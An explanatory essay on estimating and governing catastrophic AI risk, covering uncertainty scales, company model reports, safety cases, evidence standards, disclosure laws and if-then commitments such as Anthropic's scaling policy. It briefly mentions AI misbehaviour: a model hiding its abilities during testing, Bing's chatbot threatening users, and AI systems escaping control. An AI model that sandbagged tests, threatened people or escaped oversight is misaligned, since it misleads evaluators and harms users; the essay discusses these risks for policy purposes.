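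Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, object more fundamentally that acting on a Belief and a Plausibility still requires choosing a probability. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. The two experts above leave the minister with a Belief of 9% and a Plausibility of 45%, which supports either decision. To choose, the minister has to decide how much of the ignorance, the 36 points between those figures, to count as catastrophe. Counting 30% of it gives a probability of about 20%, so anyone who counts more should buy the safeguard.

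Bayesians can also describe ignorance in their own terms, by saying how far a probability would move with new evidence. Lohn replies that spreading probability over a range forces people to assume a shape for the distribution, which they can rarely justify.

The Bayesians seem right about decisions, and Lohn seems right that a probability alone gives decision-makers too little information. The positions are close, since Lohn mainly wants better communication and doesn't claim that Belief and Plausibility are more accurate. He also expects that high Plausibility could lead to more aggressive policy. That is a reason for caution, because a Plausibility of 99.7% may only mean that nobody has looked for evidence against a danger, and the least studied dangers would then always seem the most urgent.

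### Words for likelihood and confidence

Two professions that advise governments already separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told lead authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then used both ratings to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high, and rated likelihood on a separate scale.

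American intelligence analysts follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also has seven bands of likelihood, but they cover different ranges:

| Wording | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
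| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would call it "about as likely as not", so a word from either scale is of little use without its number. Neither scale suits rare catastrophes. Righetti estimates that a capable AI system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, an almost sevenfold increase, yet both figures count as "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

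The rules for combining likelihood with confidence are more useful than the words. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally reserve a stated likelihood for findings that deserve high or very high confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so and not give a number or use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Under these rules, a chapter on AI catastrophe would probably not give a p(doom).

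Intelligence analysts can't always wait for high confidence. ODNI lets them give a likelihood on weaker evidence, provided they explain the uncertainty and don't put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, where readers may confuse them. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, an analyst can sensibly have moderate confidence in a judgment that one country will probably invade another, but can't sensibly call the invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment, because near-certainty needs strong evidence.

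Lohn's formula can give a high probability even when ignorance is high. For example, the triplet [0.095, 0.005, 0.9] is 90% ignorance, yet it gives a probability of 95%. An expert who knows that little should not be nearly certain, so analysts should be wary of the formula when ignorance is high.

AI reports could borrow from both systems. The second International AI Safety Report called it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would stall, continue or speed up dramatically, but "plausible" is on neither scale. Readers can tell from it that they shouldn't rule out any of the three, but not which to expect. An intelligence analyst might write that the yearly chance of an epidemic in Righetti's AI scenario is about 1%, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because nobody knows how many people would try.

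### Showing the reasons

A stated level of confidence can be wrong, so readers need to see what it is based on. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Reasoning transparency*, explained that Open Philanthropy wanted the analyses it read and wrote to open with a summary that links to the details, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and say how confident the author is in each major claim and what support they have for it.

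Of these practices, stating what kind of support a claim has does the most to stop readers from mistaking a guess for a finding. Muehlhauser lists many kinds of support, from careful study of research the author can assess to a vague impression from conversations. He quotes his own estimate that developing a better way to measure sleep would cost $2–20 million, along with his warning that the figure came from vague memories and could be wrong by a factor of ten. He also told readers of his report on consciousness that he had held its four main assumptions before he began, so that they could avoid treating those assumptions as results of his research.

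One of his examples concerns AI. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This comes close to what Lohn wants, since readers can see how much of the estimate would probably survive new evidence. In another example, Open Philanthropy said that it was not clearly possible to build an advanced AI agent that avoided certain safety problems, and explained that its reasons came from reading and many informal conversations and were hard to summarise. That explanation is honest, but critics can't check the conversations.

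Openness also takes time. Muehlhauser says most analyses don't warrant as much transparency as a charity review that had 125 endnotes. Open Philanthropy had already said that explaining nearly all of its thinking was not an appropriate goal for it. Authors also can't disclose biases they haven't noticed, so outside reviewers are needed.

Reviewers can find errors the author missed, but they may also start to think like the author. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to numbers they have already seen. They suggest that each member write down an estimate before discussion starts. Righetti could have reduced his draft's influence on his eleven reviewers by asking for their figures twice, before and after they read it. The first set would have been a more independent check on his numbers, and the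 second a better check on his arguments.

### When companies grade their own systems

Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from the companies that sell the systems. They usually publish it in a model report, which describes a new model and the tests run on it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues from GovAI, METR and elsewhere (2025) found that these reports often leave out basic details of the tests. After consulting 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, they wrote a standard for what a report should include about chemical and biological benchmarks.

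STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. They cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and marked it, how they got the model to perform, how the model and people scored, and what the company concluded. The company should state in advance which result would show that the model has a dangerous ability and which would rule it out. Otherwise it can look at the score first and then decide that the score isn't worrying.

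The criteria also guard against false reassurance from low scores. A model may do badly on a biology test because it was poorly tested or because its safeguards made it refuse to answer. If a company reports only the score with safeguards on, the model will look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who got around them. Under STREAM, companies should therefore report which safeguards were active and how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. They should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether staff disagreed.

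McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases don't show that AI companies do the same, but they are a reason to give a company's own claims less weight than an outsider's.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. An outside tester would call a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 20% of the time. If the tester reports that the model is safe, the reader should lower the 20% to 5%. A company under commercial pressure might call a safe model safe just as often, but call a dangerous one safe 60% of the time. The same report from that company should lower the reader's estimate only to about 14%. An admission that hurts the company deserves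 more weight because the company has less reason to make it if it is false, although an AI company may also gain from seeming to have a powerful product.

STREAM covers only the reporting. A company could meet every criterion and still have used a poor test, though readers would then be well placed to notice. Some details could help an attacker, so companies may leave these out if they show them to an independent body and publish a statement from it. Readers then have to trust that body, which, unlike the company, isn't selling the model.

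### Seven parts, each 99.3% sure

Even a well-reported test supports only one step in the argument that a system is safe. A safety case sets out the whole argument, with the evidence for each part. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a safety case which concludes that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. That conclusion rests on two claims, that the system would not help attackers with conventional attacks and that it could not carry out new kinds of attack.

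Consider a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which have to hold. If the parts are independent, a developer must be about 99.3% sure of each (the seventh root of 0.95) to be 95% sure of the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. A full safety case is much longer. If one had 70 such parts, even 99.3% confidence in each would leave confidence in the conclusion at about 61%.

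This exposes the common mistake of being satisfied with an argument because each step looks solid. It is also the reverse of the problem with Carlsmith's six premises. A long chain of steps makes its conclusion look doubtful, whether that conclusion is catastrophe or safety. People who find one of these results convincing but dismiss the other as an artefact of multiplication should explain why they treat them differently.

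Developers can raise their confidence in a claim by adding separate arguments for it. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound give 96% confidence, since there is a 4% chance that both fail. But if both depend on the model not having hidden its abilities during testing, and there is a 10% chance that it did, together they can't give more than 90% confidence.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% confidence in claims about uncertain future events, and they find the numbers hard to estimate. They still think that trying to estimate them improves a safety case, because it makes developers look for the weakest part. They also want people outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

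### Norms for a small field

Outside researchers can share blind spots too, if they belong to the same community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites an ethnographic study which found that AI safety researchers work in close networks and rely heavily on trust and reputation, and so risk all coming to think alike. If they did, their agreement would be weak evidence, as with the ten experts who read one essay. They could also all miss justification drift, or the selection bias that may affect forecasters.

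Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would register their plans before a study, report failures as well as successes, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. They would keep a list of what they don't know, and disclose funding, conflicts of interest and any access to models that outsiders lack. For a major safety claim, they would also have an independent team try to refute it. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher, so an early idea needs little more than a clear label as conjecture, while a claim that a company uses to justify a release should meet the whole code.

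In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The pattern is still plausible, because an author can admit a weakness in a paragraph, while a replication needs another team, money and often access to the model.

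A separate audit of eight influential papers is harder to interpret. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in the accompanying table it averages 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups, and zero only for research on testing models for safety. Outside readers can find this discrepancy because Navaie published the scores. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs validation, and nobody has shown that papers following it are more reliable.

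Two rules for intelligence analysts would be especially useful to governance centres. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from their earlier ones, which would make justification drift visible at a governance centre. It also forbids them to let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgements. This rule is hard to follow for a centre that both assesses a risk and recommends a response, because its staff may find the risk easier to believe in once they have a policy to propose.

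Funding can also create a shared bias. Open Philanthropy paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project and published Carlsmith's report and Roodman's model of economic growth. It also published Thorstad's far lower estimate of the risk, so its funding didn't guarantee agreement. But a funder also chooses which questions people study, and a disclosure statement can't show which questions a different funder would have chosen. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, and that a lottery choose some of the claims that must be independently tested.

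## When is the evidence strong enough to act on?

An official who receives a careful estimate of a risk still has to decide whether to act on it. Bengio (2025), in the first *International AI Safety Report*, described two ways to get this wrong. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make the risk impossible to reduce.

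A year later, Bengio and colleagues added that early measures can also do harm, and that governments may entrench ones that don't work. They say this evidence dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect.

The first report had this problem too. The experts finished writing it on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced early results from its o3 model. On one test of abstract reasoning, o3 performed at a level that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note saying that AI had gained capabilities since the experts stopped writing.

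Failing to act when a safeguard was needed is a much easier error to notice than adopting a useless one, because everyone can see the disaster that follows. When no disaster follows a safeguard, it is hard to tell whether the safeguard worked or was never needed, so a government can pay for a useless measure for years. Neither report recommends a policy, so officials need some other way to weigh the two errors.

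### Weighing the harm against the cost

The simplest method is to compare what a measure should save with what it costs. A government should act if

p × H × r > C

where p is the probability of the harm in a given period if nobody acts, H is the size of the harm, r is the share of it that the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure over the same period, including any benefits that people give up. The measure is therefore worth its cost if p is above C / (H × r).

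Suppose a measure would prevent 20% of a $1 trillion harm. An analyst who puts the harm's yearly probability at 0.1% would expect the measure to save $200 million a year, while one who puts it at 3% would expect it to save $6 billion a year.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Probability needed | Analyst at 0.1% | Analyst at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5% | Don't act | Act |
| $100 million | 0.05% | Act | Act |

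The analysts' estimates differ by a factor of 30, but they disagree about whether to adopt the measure only if it costs between $200 million and $6 billion. Both should support it if it costs less than that and reject it if it costs more.

The rule also distinguishes between taking an unnecessary measure, where p is very low, and taking an ineffective one, where r is very low. People tend to lump both mistakes together as acting too early. If the $1 billion measure prevented 2% of the harm instead of 20%, it would be justified only if p were at least 5%, and even the more worried analyst should reject it. Evidence about whether a safeguard works can therefore matter as much as evidence about the danger.

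### What waiting is worth

A government can also wait and learn more. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that 0.1% is the right figure and a 10% chance that 3% is. The average is 0.39%, so the $1 billion measure isn't worth buying yet. But if a study could reveal the right figure, the official could buy the measure only if the figure was 3%, when it would save $5 billion a year more than it costs. Since there is a 10% chance of that, the study would be worth an average of $500 million a year. No real study would settle the question completely, but a much weaker one could still be worth paying for, so the evidence in this case is strong enough to justify research but not the measure itself.

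Now suppose the official thinks the two figures equally likely. The average is 1.55%, and the measure should save $2.1 billion a year more than it costs. Waiting a year for the study would mean giving up that $2.1 billion. In later years the official would know whether to buy the measure, which raises the average gain to $2.5 billion a year. Waiting for evidence is worth most when a measure is hard to undo. If nobody could repeal this one, waiting would pay only if the measure was going to last more than about six years. If repeal is easy, the official does best to adopt the measure now, run the study anyway, and drop the measure if the danger proves low.

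These calculations assume that the danger stays the same while the official waits, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that it may not. Where failures can spread from one connected system to the next, the harm from delay tends to multiply, while the drawbacks of acting early often only add up. Closing a border can stop an epidemic in its first weeks, when officials know little about the disease. By the time they know much more, closing it may achieve nothing, so the case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence improves.

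Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators tighten safety standards when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. How far their argument applies depends on how closely AI systems are connected to one another and to infrastructure such as power grids. They think systems in closed settings probably pose less severe risks, and they leave it to later work to determine how connected a system must be for the argument to apply.

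### Where the rule fails

The rule treats a loss as something that savings elsewhere can make up for. That is reasonable for a bad year of cyberattacks, but nobody could recover from human extinction or learn from the mistake. Analysts can try to allow for this by making H enormous, but then almost any probability justifies almost any measure. If the harm is worth $1,000 trillion, the $1 billion measure passes at a probability of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. Nobody can tell whether the risk from AI is above or below that figure, so the choice of H decides whether the measure passes.

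The rule also needs a value for p. If an official knows only that p is between 0.1% and 3%, the rule doesn't settle whether to take the $1 billion measure. Averaging the two ends would settle it, but that assumes the unknown figure is as likely to be high as low. An official who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome would act, and one who wants proof before spending public money would not, even if they agreed on every fact.

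Finally, the rule ignores who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. A company that would bear only 1% of a $1 trillion harm, and that counts only its own losses, should buy the $1 billion safeguard only if the probability is above 50%, a hundred times the figure for society as a whole. Governments can make the opposite mistake and require safeguards that aren't worth their cost, because companies and users pay for the regulations that officials write. An official may overlook, for example, a treatment that arrives two years late because of a safety regulation.

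### The call for evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to regulate the most capable AI models and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. The publication Transformer reported a sudden rise in appeals to evidence, many of them from opponents of the bill who doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic.

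In the best-known appeal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, 17 academics (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) wrote that the evidence should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They feared that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted more research on the risks, more openness from developers and, as soon as possible, ways to detect dangerous abilities early. But they didn't say how high the standard should be or which policies count as highly committal, so a reader could use their article to oppose almost any law.

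In the same month, Newsom asked three leaders of research institutions, including an author of that article, for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes a broader view of evidence, which includes simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. It points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, which has no counterpart for AI.

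In July 2025, the 17 academics returned to the subject with three co-authors and paid more attention to how governments can speed up evidence gathering. They recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers.

### How a high standard can keep evidence scarce

Casper and colleagues argue that regulators who insist on strong evidence may never get it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to study than others. A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and nine successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%.

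Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, had helped run the company's campaign of delay. He later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

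The tobacco and oil cases show that an industry can exploit doubt, but not whether today's doubts about AI are mistaken. Both dangers proved real, so to learn how often a call for more evidence is wrong, we would also need cases in which the feared harm never came. Tobacco and oil companies also misrepresented evidence they already had, which is the kind that disclosure rules can uncover. Some of the evidence about AI doesn't exist yet, and only research can produce it. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues use the same two industries as warnings but caution that AI companies may have different motives. They also give positive examples, such as seat belts and building codes, where they think regulation supported both innovation and public trust.

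Casper and colleagues make their strongest point by separating two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process rules govern how developers work, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce evidence.

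They list 15 objectives of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most capable systems, assess the risks and have outsiders assess them too. They would also document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures, monitor how people use their systems after release, and report serious incidents. The public would see redacted versions of these documents. Courts could compare a developer's practices with those of its peers, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

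Requiring written records matters because companies have a legal incentive not to keep them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible fault may help an opponent in court. If the law requires such records, a company can no longer protect itself by leaving the danger out of its files.

Developers may object that this is a burden and will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The second reply is convincing, but the first is weaker for a smaller firm that has made no such promises and would have to pay for an outside assessment.

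They also complained that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of the 17 academics had ties to AI or software companies. The 2025 article listed several such ties. The complaint was fair, but it doesn't refute the argument.

The two groups are closer on policy than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want more openness and monitoring now, and both accept that weak evidence can be a reason to hold back the most restrictive laws. They also draw on much the same facts. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor belonged to the writing group of the second International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

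Some critics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, ask for stronger justification and want reasons the public can examine before a state restricts anyone's freedom. A stricter view is that governments shouldn't take drastic action against AI until the evidence for it has survived wide scrutiny and replication. Forecasting models built for a single essay, or stories about how AI might take over, would not meet this standard. People with this view can still support general emergency preparations, such as protecting computer networks, because these cost little and help in many kinds of crisis.

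### Risk compared with what?

Many calls for evidence concern marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. If an AI model gives a would-be attacker only what a search engine already provides, restricting the model will prevent little harm. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, for example, the marginal risk is the 0.85 percentage points that a capable AI system adds to the yearly chance of an epidemic. In the decision rule, p should cover only the danger that a measure aimed at AI could remove.

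*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk, the increase in risk due to AI, for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that it creates, such as AI systems escaping control. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill ten, a 5% rise in each means 5,000 more heart attack deaths a year but, on average, only 0.5 more shark deaths.

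The difficulty is choosing what to compare a new model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Under its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download. Microsoft's assessment therefore depends partly on how much risk other companies have already accepted.

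Risk can build up unnoticed when each new AI model is compared only with those already on sale. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, compared with the best model on sale. If ten models in a row each add 0.1 points, every one passes, but the total risk rises by one point. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the best one on sale at a fixed date, or by also limiting the total risk.

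Competition makes the problem worse if companies also compare a new model with those they expect from rivals, because each can then justify a reckless release by arguing that the others will be reckless too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparing a new model with every available model, since some widely used ones lack adequate safeguards.

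Marginal risk is still useful for deciding how closely to examine a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies it to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A release that surpasses the best closed models would get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would get a lighter check. But the framework warns that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines, and that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm people may later do with the model.

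People who want proof of marginal risk before any new law are asking for something hard to produce. The investor Martin Casado, for instance, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of earlier computer systems. If nobody has to make that comparison, evidence may be lacking mainly because too little testing has been done, rather than because the danger is small.

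### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental and health policy, lets governments act before a danger is fully proven. Lawyers disagree about how much it demands. Under the weaker reading in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it justifies restrictions on an uncertain danger but does not require them. That reading can help protect a state from claims under international economic law. Stronger forms require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

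Critics say the precautionary principle fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up too many of the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues answer that when a harm could spread quickly, the cost-benefit test may favour precaution. Both can be right about different uses of AI. Precaution is also a less clear guide than it sounds, since delaying a useful medical system can also lead to deaths.

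The stronger forms shift the burden of proof, which can change the outcome even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose the law sets the limit at a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and anyone can show only that the chance is between 0.1% and 3%. The company may release its model if the regulator must prove that the chance is above the limit, but not if the company must prove that it is below. Bengio describes both arrangements among the schemes that companies and governments are developing. Some require safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

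There is a good case for placing the burden of proof on developers, who know most about their systems, profit from them and can test them most cheaply. But some claims are nearly impossible to prove. To be 95% sure that an AI agent misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 independent runs without a single failure. For a threshold of one run in a million, the tester needs about three million, and the test conditions would still have to match real use. A law that required this standard for every release would effectively ban releases, whatever the true risk.

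Governments should need stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. They need little evidence of danger to require companies to register their largest models, because registration is a light burden and officials can drop the requirement. They should have to show much more to stop a company from releasing a model, unless the potential harm from the model is both severe and irreversible.

Many disputes that seem to be about the evidence are about these two questions. Someone who calls the evidence for AI risk too weak often has an expensive or permanent restriction in mind, while someone who calls it strong enough may be thinking of a reporting rule. They may agree once they name the measure and say who would have to prove what. For the most expensive measures, though, they would still have to settle how likely the harm is. If a measure against the $1 trillion harm cost $40 billion a year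 and prevented 20% of the harm, it would be worth its cost only if the yearly probability of the harm were above 20%. Analysts who put that probability at 3% and 25% would then reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about the burden of proof.

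## What do researchers advise while the evidence is thin?

Analysts who put the yearly chance of a disaster at 3% and at 25% won't agree on a $40 billion restriction, and no study is likely to resolve their disagreement soon. Researchers who advise governments therefore look for measures that make sense before it is resolved. Some want laws that produce evidence, and some want companies and governments to promise now what they will do if a danger appears. Others would build up the state's ability to regulate later, or prepare society to withstand failures that still occur.

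### Making companies show what they know

Some of the uncertainty about AI is limited to people outside the companies that build it. Staff at those companies know how a model did in its tests and what went wrong recently, and a law can require them to share that information. Casper and colleagues favor such laws because they produce evidence. Several American states have moved in this direction, including California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

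*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, compares two ways a company can share information, by publishing it or by sending it to officials in confidence. Published documents let academics and campaigners check a company's claims, but publishing trade secrets would harm the company. Confidential reports can go into much more detail, but they help only if the officials who read them understand them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mostly on publication, requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their policies for catastrophic risks. These policies are much like the documents that leading companies already wrote voluntarily.

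SB 53 also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address them. California law protects other staff who report that someone broke the law, but that protection may not cover the most important warnings. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal. They support a federal bill that would protect employees who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

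California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The federal government could still weaken both laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year, none of which is a statute: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by a federal agency.

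Congress could pass a law that limits state regulation of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June. In July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

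Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stronger state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say she may go ahead without Obernolte. At a 1 December debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, neither a Utah legislator nor a privacy campaigner expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and the head of a technology trade group questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

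Support for disclosure is unusually broad. When the Biden administration proposed that developers report their safety tests and security measures to the government, none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

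Outside audits are harder to get right. The trade group's head, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standard. The Utah legislator, Doug Fiefia, worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Without an agreed measure of danger, an auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan but has little basis for judging whether the plan was good enough.

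Incident reports can also mislead. If companies report 20 incidents one year and 60 the next, their systems may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them three times as much. If a law required companies to report incidents but not some measure of use, regulators couldn't calculate the rate of incidents per use.

### If a capability appears, then act

With an if-then commitment, a company decides in advance how it will respond to certain evidence, because evidence changes little if nobody has decided what to do about it. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea for AI companies. A company would say that training or releasing a model with a certain ability is unsafe unless certain protections are in place. For instance, if a model could help novices make a biological weapon, the company would need filters that are hard to get around and good security against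 theft.

This helps when people disagree about timing. Someone who expects a dangerous ability next year and someone who expects it in 2040 can agree on what should happen when it arrives. A sceptic who thinks it will never arrive gives up very little by agreeing. Karnofsky hoped these policies would push companies to prepare protections early and to try out measures that laws could later require. A long voluntary pause was not one of his main aims.

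Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar policies. Governments can use the same form. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work if the Secretary finds "an imminent catastrophic risk".

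An if-then rule needs a trigger, and the easiest one to measure is the computing power used to train a model. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 calculations to decide which models need extra scrutiny. But computing power and cost are poor guides to danger. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that, within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its best reasoning system.

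A capability threshold is closer to the harm because it specifies what a model must be able to do before extra protections apply. A risk threshold goes further by limiting how likely a given harm may be. For example, in American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

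GovAI's Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds address harm directly, and they put cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, so companies can spend safety money where it does the most good. Fixing a limit in advance also prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

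Righetti's model of bioterrorism illustrates how this would work. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add no more than 0.16 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. In the model, each percentage point that AI adds to science graduates' success rate in the laboratory raises that chance by about 0.03 points, if nothing else changes. The capability threshold would then be a gain of five points in a randomised trial, which a company can test for.

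The threshold depends on the model's assumptions. If people attempt such attacks ten times as often as Righetti thinks, the right threshold is half a point, and if they attempt them a tenth as often, it is 50 points. His own range for the number of attempts covers a factor of 100. The gain is also hard to measure, since the trial with 153 novices could not distinguish a five-point gain from none. Koessler and her co-authors seem right that such a calculation should inform a threshold but not decide it.

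### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic came to think it had promised more than it could deliver. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it moved protection against theft by foreign states to the recommendations.

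Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which GovAI published on 5 March, set out the company's reasons. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because it would then have to add very costly protections or even pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that he felt this pressure, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it.

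He also describes a problem with the "if". Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its model posed little biological risk. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The original scheme had assumed that a model would cross a clear threshold, early enough to prevent harm but late enough to alarm governments. Instead, there was a wide grey zone where the company couldn't show that its model was safe and nobody else could show that it was dangerous. A company that paused there might be accused of raising a false alarm.

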